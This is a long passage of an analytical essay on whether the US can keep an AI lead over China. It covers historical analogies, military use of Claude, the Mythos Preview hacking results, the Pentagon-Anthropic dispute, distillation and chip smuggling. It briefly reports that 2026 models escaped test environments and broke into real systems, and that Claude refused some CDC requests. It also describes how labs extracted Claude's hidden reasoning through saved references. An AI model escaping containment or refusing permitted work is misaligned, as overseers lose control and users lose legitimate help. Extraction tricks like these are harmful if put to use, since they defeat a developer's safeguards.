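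Some Americans and Britons argued for using the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's bomb programme early. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Supporters of preventive war argued that the danger would only grow, and they were right, since twenty years later the Soviet Union could have destroyed the United States. But judging by the Harmon figures, an attack in 1948 or 1949 would probably have started a long war in Europe rather than brought a quick victory. Preventive war also met strong moral opposition. In 1950 the Truman administration formally rejected it, and the air force suspended a general who had boasted that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

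Mateusz, in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, uses this restraint to argue that the United States probably wouldn't attack China to protect a lead in AI. The early 1950s are better evidence for this than the late 1940s, because by 1953 the United States had over a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps 120. But even then, an American president couldn't count on destroying every Soviet bomb. Nobody has yet seen how a government behaves when it believes it can disarm a rival with little harm to itself.

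### Predicting the end of the monopoly

American experts disagreed widely about how long the monopoly would last. In 1944 the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant expected a lead of three or four years. Groves, who thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium ore, expected about 20. By 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most likely. It repeated this forecast on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test. By then an American aircraft had collected radioactive dust from the explosion, and Truman announced the test on 23 September.

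The CIA knew little about Soviet uranium supplies and even less about Soviet espionage. The first Soviet bomb closely copied the American plutonium design, which Klaus Fuchs and other spies had handed over. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimates that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without the spies, so espionage saved it roughly two years. Even with the stolen design, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build a reactor and separate plutonium.

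A stolen AI model is much easier to use than a stolen bomb design, which is useless without plutonium, because the model's weights are the finished product. Chips limit how many copies the thief can run, as uranium limited how many bombs a country could build, but even one copy of a strong hacking model is useful. A leader in AI that made the CIA's mistake would therefore have less time to correct it.

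### HMS Dreadnought

A leader can also damage its own position by innovating. In 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought, a battleship with ten heavy guns, where earlier ones usually had four, and steam turbines that made it faster. Britain also had about 50 older battleships, roughly twice as many as Germany. The new ship made nearly all of them second-rate, along with Germany's, which left the two countries much closer to equal. Germany commissioned its first comparable ship in October 1909, less than three years after Dreadnought entered service. Britain had to build a second fleet to stay ahead, and by August 1914 it had 29 modern capital ships to Germany's 17.

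Critics accused the British navy of throwing away its own advantage. The navy's best defence was that Japan and the United States were already designing similar ships, so Britain could only choose whether to be first. American AI labs are in much the same position when they find a better way to train models.

The comparison with Dreadnought is weaker for equipment, because a new AI model usually runs on the same chips as the old one and so doesn't make a country's data centres obsolete. A training method that needed far less compute would be a closer parallel, because it would make the American lead in compute less valuable, especially if rivals learned the method.

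### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961 many Americans believed that the Soviet Union led in long-range missiles, when in fact the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to America. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In August 1958 American intelligence judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, tended to give the highest estimates.

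President Eisenhower doubted that the missile gap existed, partly because of photographs from secret flights over the Soviet Union, but he couldn't publish them without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the missile gap in 1960 and won. Satellite photographs then showed that the gap did not exist. In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles at 10 to 25, which was still too high.

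The false belief that the Soviet Union led in missiles had consequences after officials had corrected it. Kennedy expanded the missile programme, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In October 1961 his administration announced how far ahead the United States was. Khrushchev's bluff had failed, and a year later he was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba. Many historians see this partly as a cheap way to make up the difference.

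Secrecy, boasting, and organisations that benefit from alarm are also present in AI. Mistakes about AI may be harder to correct, because satellite images can show a launch pad or a large data centre but not how good an unreleased model is.

### The Gulf War

In 1991 a technological lead produced a decisive military victory. An American-led coalition drove Iraq's large army out of Kuwait after 38 days of bombing and 100 hours of ground fighting. American tank crews could see and hit Iraqi tanks at night and in dust storms, from distances at which the Iraqis couldn't hit back. Stealth aircraft and guided bombs disabled air defences and command posts. Situational Awareness puts the coalition's dead at 292, Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000, and the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. A two-year lead in AI would therefore match the coalition's lead only if military technology advanced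 at least ten times as fast.

In *Victory Misunderstood* (1996), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that losses in the 1991 Gulf War were so one-sided because the coalition used better weapons against badly prepared troops. Iraqi units often failed to dig in properly or post adequate lookouts, and coalition crews were trained well enough to exploit these mistakes. On this view, the same weapons would have achieved much less against a skilled opponent. The coalition also benefited from having almost six months to bring its forces to the region and from facing an opponent without nuclear weapons.

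The victory was also politically limited. It freed Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Mateusz adds that later American wars in Afghanistan and Iraq failed to produce the governments Washington wanted, despite an enormous advantage in power. China has nuclear weapons and a modern army, so the Gulf War is a poor guide to what a few months' lead in AI could do against it.

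### Who can adopt, who can copy, and who can spread

Three theories help explain why some leads faded and others lasted. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money it takes and how much an armed force has to reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but required relatively little reorganisation, so a rich and determined state could get them. Aircraft carriers required a lot of both, and few navies mastered them. When the main obstacle is reorganisation, a wealthy leader can lose its lead to a newer force with fewer established practices to change.

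Using a frontier model costs far less than training one, so reorganisation is likely to be the main obstacle to military use. An army that uses a chatbot for its existing paperwork will gain less than one that changes who plans operations and how quickly it approves them. Horowitz's theory therefore helps to explain why one country might take much longer than another to field AI.

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding applies a similar idea to whole economies. He argues that countries rise more by spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or computing, through many industries than by inventing it first, and that this spread depends on training large numbers of ordinary engineers. Japan, one of his main cases, overtook the United States in memory chips, with some help from the VLSI project. But the United States trained more software engineers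 and spread computing more widely, and Japan never became the leading economy. If Ding is right, AI adoption, where the United States ranks only 21st, matters more than a four-month gap between the best models. However, the changes he describes took decades, and AI could spread faster if it did much of the adopting company's engineering itself.

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli are more optimistic about keeping a lead. In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), they argue that modern weapons have become too complex to copy easily. Germany matched the British battleship Dreadnought in about three years. The American F-22 fighter entered service in 2005, and China's counterpart, the J-20, entered service twelve years later with weaker engines, even though Chinese hackers had stolen much American military data. Stolen plans don't include the experience of the thousands of engineers who know why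 earlier versions failed.

AI developers also have this kind of experience, and a rival can't download it. But the weights contain much of what that experience produced, so a thief who copies them gets a working model without understanding how to make it. This was never possible with a battleship or a jet engine. The thief would still have to work out how to build the next model, and at the present pace the stolen one would be behind the frontier within months. Gilli and Gilli's argument therefore applies best to the satellites, drones and command networks that a model would have to work with. A rival would get none of these by copying the model, and a lead in building them could last for years after the lead in models had ended.

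## Field evidence: what militaries have gained from frontier AI

Since 2024, when American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, there has been more direct evidence of how AI might spread through an armed force than comparisons with battleships and jet engines can provide. It is fairly easy to find out which models these agencies have obtained, but much harder to tell whether the models made the agencies stronger. The main exception is computer security, because software companies publish many of the flaws they find and fix.

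### Confirmed use and unknown effects

The best account of an American deployment comes from Anthropic's 2026 lawsuit against the Pentagon. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a group of models for national-security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year contract worth up to $200 million to expand the department's use of AI. The terms of use allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive hacking. According to The Cipher Brief, Anthropic was the first company to put frontier models on classified government networks.

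Claude has also played some part in combat. Federal judges wrote in an April 2026 order that the Pentagon had used Claude "in connection with various military operations" since 2024, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports that the military has confirmed using AI in the war with Iran and said that humans made the final decisions. Segal identifies Claude as one of these "advanced AI tools", a term that could cover many products.

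None of this establishes a military gain. Supporting an operation could mean summarising reports for a planner or proposing targets for bombing, which would affect the fighting very differently. American forces were also far stronger than Iran's, so we can't tell from the course of the war what Claude added. To measure that, the Pentagon would have to compare similar units with and without the model, for example by counting the targets each unit checked in a day and the mistakes it made. The Pentagon hasn't published such a comparison, if it has made one.

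The best hint of a military benefit comes from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, who told Anthropic's executives in February 2026 that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". He was threatening to ban the company at the time, so he had little reason to flatter it.

The evidence from China is weaker. Anthropic writes that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and help with hacking. The Cipher Brief cites an analysis by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, which links DeepSeek to the modernisation of military health care. Hospital work is a plausible early use for a chatbot, and much less alarming than use in drone units. Both accounts come from organisations that want a harder American line on China. A purchase also shows only that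 someone in the PLA wanted the model, and we don't know whether any Chinese unit can fly a useful swarm with it.

These purchases don't necessarily contradict The Cairo Review's finding that Chinese labs have little to do with the arms industry. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the PLA can download a model and adapt it without the company's help or knowledge.

### What Mythos Preview could do

There is much better evidence about hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave it to chosen defenders, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a model as good. The programme, called Project Glasswing, included up to $100 million of free use. Its partners included the Firefox developer Mozilla, Amazon's cloud division AWS, the network company Cloudflare and the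 security company Palo Alto Networks.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separately examines the two skills an attacker needs. The first is finding a flaw, such as a place where a program accepts more data than it has room for. The second is exploiting the flaw by working out what data to send to make the program crash or run the attacker's commands.

Mythos Preview was a large advance in exploitation. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test that skill, and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead. The error ranges are wide (3 to 13 months for Mythos Preview and 1 to 5 for GPT-5.5), but other tests support the finding. On Cooling Tower, one of AISI's simulated networks, Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, while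 every other model had failed all of its attempts. Sceptics who rated Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 about equal had mostly relied on an early version of Mythos Preview, or on tests that both models had nearly mastered.

It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws, though defenders certainly found more of them. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. Palo Alto Networks reported that frontier models, including OpenAI's, did a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. According to Anthropic, Firefox fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in April as in an average month of 2025. Mozilla rated the model as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw.

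But the companies were also searching much harder than before, with a great deal of free computing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same resources. The start-up AISLE reported that even some small open-weight models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had used to advertise Mythos Preview.

Curl, a widely used program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already run several AI scanners over its code. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more than the earlier tools.

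Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in this area was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws mattered. That can save a lot of work. If a team needs two hours to check each of 100 reports and 80 are false, it spends ten hours for every real flaw it confirms. If 20 are false, it spends two and a half.

### What the defenders' head start was worth

Project Glasswing gave its members a head start of at most about seven months. In November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the newer Mythos 5 in British tests. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects the closed models of late 2026 to have open-weight equivalents in 2027. So the defenders of important software will probably have to repeat this work with every generation of models and install the fixes within months.

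A large part of the gain also went to other countries. Repairing Firefox protects users in Beijing as well as in Washington, and it removes flaws that American spies might have wanted to use. A country gets an advantage over its rivals only when it uses the model on networks that it alone controls, or keeps some flaws secret and uses them to attack. The National Security Agency (NSA) has reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks, which would be an example of the second, but the results are secret.

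Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to get further into American infrastructure. This is plausible, because a state has no duty to report the flaws it finds. One Chinese analyst whom Anthropic quotes had the opposite fear, writing that China was "still sharpening our swords" while its opponent had a machine gun.

AISI's tests can't show how well such an attack would work on a real network, because its simulated networks have had no active human defenders. On a real network, someone may notice an alarm, disconnect a machine or change the passwords halfway through. Suppose an attack takes 32 steps, like the one AISI set for Kimi K3, and each step has a 5 percent chance of alerting the defenders. The chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^32, or about 19 percent. A model that succeeds every time on a network without defenders would then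 fail about four times out of five, unless it moved faster than the defenders could react.

In 2026, several American companies disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and broken into real systems. These break-ins are better evidence that models can enter real systems, but they are little evidence of how models would perform against a military network whose defenders expect an attack. The low price of attacks does favour the attacker, though. In AISI's tests, a successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42, so someone with no particular target could afford thousands of attempts.

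### Discoveries in cryptography

In late 2026 AI began to threaten some of the encryption that protects messages, payments and software updates. Google DeepMind announced in November that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA, an old form of a common encryption method (Digg, *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA*). Specialists had long advised people to stop using such short keys. Martin reports that the US government issued a broader public warning, which said AI companies had told officials of new findings that weaken some of the encryption people rely on today.

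Martin adds that, according to other reports, the NSA pressed AI companies to limit such research. In December Anthropic announced that it would block all customers from using Claude to work on breaking encryption.

A government gains most from this kind of discovery while nobody else knows about it. An agency that can break a rival's encryption can read the rival's messages, including old ones it has stored, until the rival changes its methods. Publishing the weakness helps everyone switch to safer encryption but gives up that advantage. There is no public evidence that any government has used an AI discovery in this way.

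The NSA's position was unusual because the discoveries came from private companies, which could publish them or sell access to the models that made them. Anthropic's block covers only its own models, so a foreign agency can do the same research with an open-weight model once one becomes good enough.

### Weeks for software, years for weapons

Anthropic's claim that a state can field a new AI capability in weeks and The Cipher Brief's claim that armed forces need years both fit some of the known cases:

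| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| From the announcement of Mythos Preview to its reported use by the NSA | Weeks |
| Removing Claude from Pentagon systems | Up to 180 days allowed |
| Setting up the Autonomous Warfare Command | 12 months planned |
| Vetting Anthropic for top-secret work | 18 months |
| Delivering the first version of a major weapon | Almost 12 years on average |

The last figure is an estimate from 2025 by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress.

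The NSA needed only a few weeks because it was adding one more model after years of preparation, and it already had the computers, data and analysts. The Pentagon spent 18 months vetting Anthropic before the company could support classified projects, and each new version of Claude needs its own approval. Cloud companies and the Pentagon check its security, give it tasks that resemble real work, and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. A deployed Claude model never changes, so the Pentagon gets improvements only by replacing the model and testing the new one. By the fielding calculation, three months of testing would use up a three-month lead if the rival did no testing.

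Units at the front will wait longer than headquarters to benefit from frontier AI. The Cipher Brief points out that most military AI needs a network connection, which an enemy will try to cut early in a war. OpenAI's Pentagon contract gives access to the company's models only through the cloud, so the armed forces can't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026 the army announced ARIA, a project to develop AI that works with poor communications or none, but it is at an early stage. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most military AI projects stall after the prototype works but before commanders trust the system. These projects need, for instance, clean data and a clear rule about who is responsible for mistakes.

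Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* that the command is meant to fix a purchasing system that can't keep up with technology.

According to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the Pentagon is to choose a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach "initial operational capability" by 1 October. Creating the command requires a law from Congress, but if Congress doesn't pass one, the memo allows Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

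Twelve months is fast for the Pentagon, but by then the United States will have a headquarters and perhaps no additional drones. American labs will probably have replaced their best models several times in that period. Horowitz's theory predicts this kind of delay. China's timetable for comparable changes isn't public, so we can't tell which country fields AI faster.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

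In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough to kill without human control, and that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address.

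Hegseth thought the government should decide how to use its tools within the law, and in January 2026 he ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" clause. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, made the Pentagon's most practical complaint. By his account, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. No commander would want to wait for a supplier's approval during an attack.

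On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he threatened to either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without limits. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

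The formal designation followed on 3 March and was the first against an American company, according to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026). The next morning Michael sent Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Michael's memorandum justifying the designation described Claude as a "black box" that Anthropic could disable or alter during a war. The evidence in court didn't support this. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has it. It also couldn't enforce its two limits, which existed only in the contract. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, but argued that it couldn't trust the company.

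Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two different laws, and the courts reached opposite results. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The court also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in that case's law, which is the danger that an adversary will sabotage or spy on a system. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't impose a boycott. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government would probably appeal.

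The other case concerned a 2018 law on the security of federal purchases and went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They thought financial harm to one company mattered less than the Pentagon's freedom to obtain AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

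The majority's worry about unpredictable models is reasonable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that one judge said at the May hearing that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work". This had already happened in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. But the same worry would also apply to OpenAI's and Google's models, so it doesn't explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic.

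In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motives (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the court would probably grant it, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). While the request is pending, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, but the California ruling blocks the wider boycott.

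The Pentagon's ban has odd gaps. The government said in court that, under the designation the California court later struck down, a contractor could still have used Claude to write software for a military security system, as long as Claude wasn't part of the system. The law firm Wiley summarises these statements in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

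### Depending on private suppliers

The Pentagon could expel Anthropic because it had other suppliers, and OpenAI accepted the terms that Anthropic had refused. Banning the best supplier sets the armed forces back by however far the next-best one trails. If OpenAI is two months behind and the whole American lead over China is four months, the armed forces lose half of that lead. In April 2026 the setback would have been larger in hacking, where Mythos Preview was about four months further ahead of the trend than GPT-5.5.

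Ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Amodei was at the White House discussing how to work together on it, and around the same time news outlets reported that the NSA was using the model. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so one part of the department was apparently adopting Anthropic's newest product while another was removing its older ones. Yet the Pentagon reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation in June (Miller, 2026, *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told*), and Michael repeated in September that it still applied.

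An AI supplier's power over the armed forces comes mainly from controlling access to its future models. If Anthropic objects to an operation, the copy of Claude on a classified server keeps working, but it soon falls behind the frontier, and the Pentagon needs Anthropic's cooperation to replace it with a newer version. The faster AI improves, the sooner losing a supplier affects a government.

Harsh treatment of one supplier may also discourage others. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what could make them a supply-chain risk. Some employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, their employers' competitor. A company that earns most of its money from ordinary customers could decide that defence contracts aren't worth the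 danger. It could also accept any lawful use without arguing, as the Pentagon presumably hopes.

The PLA doesn't have this problem with DeepSeek. It can run the published weights on its own computers for as long as it likes, even without a network connection. Open-weight models could give the Pentagon the same independence, but they are weaker than the models its closed suppliers sell, and its rivals could download them too.

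## Case records: how a lead is lost

A Chinese lab can try to match the best American models by copying their answers, obtaining American chips, stealing the weights, or working out the methods itself. Companies, prosecutors and intelligence agencies have documented some of these routes in detail. But no one opens a case when a lab invents something at home, so the records probably make copying look more important relative to invention than it is.

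### Distillation

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so Chinese labs reach it through proxy services, which open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards and resell the access. The most valuable material to copy is the reasoning Claude produces before it answers, because it teaches a model trained on it how to reach a solution. Claude normally shows only a summary of this reasoning, with a coded reference to the full version. Moonshot and DeepSeek found that they could save this reference, open a new session and get Claude to turn it back into text.

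Anthropic described these campaigns in two reports. The first, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed 13 million of those exchanges to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic identified Moonshot partly because details in the requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff.

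The second report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), followed in September. It accused seven Chinese labs and gave figures for five:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
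| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, nearly twelve times the February figure. The labs may have copied more, or Anthropic may have become better at detecting the copying.

If the average exchange was 2,000 tokens long, Alibaba collected about 300 billion tokens. Developers first train a large model on tens of trillions of tokens, so Claude's answers could supply only a percent or two of that data. They would matter much more later in training, when the developer teaches the model to carry out tasks and needs fewer but better examples.

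Moonshot also forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as Kimi's. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days. One customer, who probably worked with the Chinese armed forces, uploaded surveillance footage of a man in Chengdu, which Moonshot passed on to Anthropic, an American company. Distillation can therefore expose the secrets of the copier's customers as well as those of the developer being copied.

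Anthropic hasn't published its logs, so outsiders can't check the figures, but the American government supports the accusations. In September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly named six Chinese companies, including all those in the table except Xiaomi. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also wrote that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the cost of the copied data. They said only that the Chinese government was "likely" aware. CyberScoop reports that the agencies inferred the importance of distillation from its scale, which is better evidence of how much the labs want Claude's answers than of how much those answers improve their models.

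### The charge against Moonshot

Kimi K3 alarmed many Americans when Moonshot released it in July 2026. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that the gap had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks" (Shen, *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, 2026). Four days later Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. He presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into Kimi K3 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026).

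A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, replied sarcastically that Fable had gone public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (2026) quotes him along with researchers who called the accusation "political" and "reckless". Xian left out the three days in June when Fable was on sale before the Commerce Department's order, but even with those days Moonshot had the model for less than three weeks. That is far too little time to train Kimi K3 from scratch. It could be enough to add some of Fable's answers near the end of training, given that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model in a day.

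Anthropic's September report supports a different accusation from the one Kratsios made. It describes Moonshot extracting reasoning from Claude Opus, an older and weaker line of models, and identifies only Zhipu as targeting Fable. So there is good evidence that Moonshot distilled Claude, but very little that it distilled Fable.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats Kimi K3's weakness at hacking as further evidence for the charge, since Claude's safeguards would have kept hacking out of the copied answers. But a model would show the same weakness if its developer had put little effort into hacking. If the weakness had an 80 percent chance of appearing in a heavily distilled model and a 60 percent chance in any other, someone who began at 50 percent should raise the probability of heavy distillation only to 57 percent. The inference is weaker still because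 Anthropic's own research found that distillation can improve a model's hacking even when the copied answers contain little about the subject.

Less than four months after Kimi K3, Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in British hacking tests. Anthropic had seen no attempt to distil Mythos 5, which isn't on general sale. Moonshot may have distilled hacking skills from another American lab's model, or trained its own model on practice targets, where a computer can check whether an attack worked.

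### Making models harder to copy

Anthropic's defences can thwart an individual campaign. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. Its staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's best model, which they judged less well guarded. When Anthropic banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, the company moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban them together. It can also require users to prove their identity. Since Fable 5.1, it has stopped new accounts from editing the conversation preceding Claude's reasoning, a common way to extract that reasoning.

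The three agencies also suggested secretly giving suspected distillers slightly worse answers, which would be risky for ordinary customers. Suppose one customer in a thousand is a distiller, and a detector catches 95 percent of distillers but wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. Out of 100,000 customers, it would flag 95 distillers and 999 honest customers. More than nine in ten of the customers given worse answers would be honest, and they wouldn't know why their answers had become worse.

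Penalties might deter the companies more. Anthropic has pointed out to lawmakers that Alibaba trades on the New York Stock Exchange, which makes it accountable to American regulators. In June Reuters reported that Washington planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist. The administration didn't go ahead, and Lawfare describes the wider trade relationship with China as the obstacle.

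It is also unclear which law distillation breaks. It violates Anthropic's terms of service, and paying with stolen cards is fraud, but several researchers argued in July that nobody holds copyright in a model's output. Lichtenberg (2026) places the dispute within a longer debate about the line between fraud and normal industry practice. Anthropic's position is awkward because it agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had taken from pirate libraries.

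China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, rejected the American charges in July and said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. After the agencies' September notice, the ministry called distillation "a common practice" and threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies, according to Sinocism's translation in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The comparison is only partly fair, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their models and invite others to build on them, whereas Anthropic forbids Chinese companies to use Claude.

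### Chips

In the largest smuggling case, federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China, as Anthropic notes in its *2028* paper. If the servers cost $40,000 per H100-equivalent of computing power, that sum would buy about 62,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of what Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, a single group supplied a noticeable share of the whole trade. Anthropic wants Washington to spend more on enforcement, which would be easier against a few very large smugglers than against thousands of small ones.

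A Chinese company can also use American chips without importing them. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, train their main models in data centres in Southeast Asia on chips that they couldn't legally buy for use in China. American law restricts the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by mid-May the Senate hadn't passed the bill.

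Licensed sales have so far mattered less. Washington decided to allow exports of the H200, an older Nvidia chip, but Beijing made Chinese companies seek approval before buying it. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites remarks by the American commerce secretary suggesting that China hadn't bought any by the spring of 2026. Beijing seems willing to slow its own labs somewhat to protect its chip makers.

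Chinese AI chip makers have grown quickly. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese companies had 41 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. Before 2023, Nvidia alone had at least 90 percent. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and another Chinese company, Cambricon, planned to make 500,000. These numbers are consistent with the analysis in which Huawei makes only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, because export controls have shrunk the Chinese market, each Chinese chip is weaker, and Nvidia sells worldwide.

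China's production of advanced chips is limited mainly by a lack of machines. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses very short wavelengths of light to print very fine patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells EUV machines, and it is not allowed to sell them to China. Chinese factories instead use older equipment to print the pattern in several passes, which is slow and spoils many chips. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

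### Do export controls slow China or spur it?

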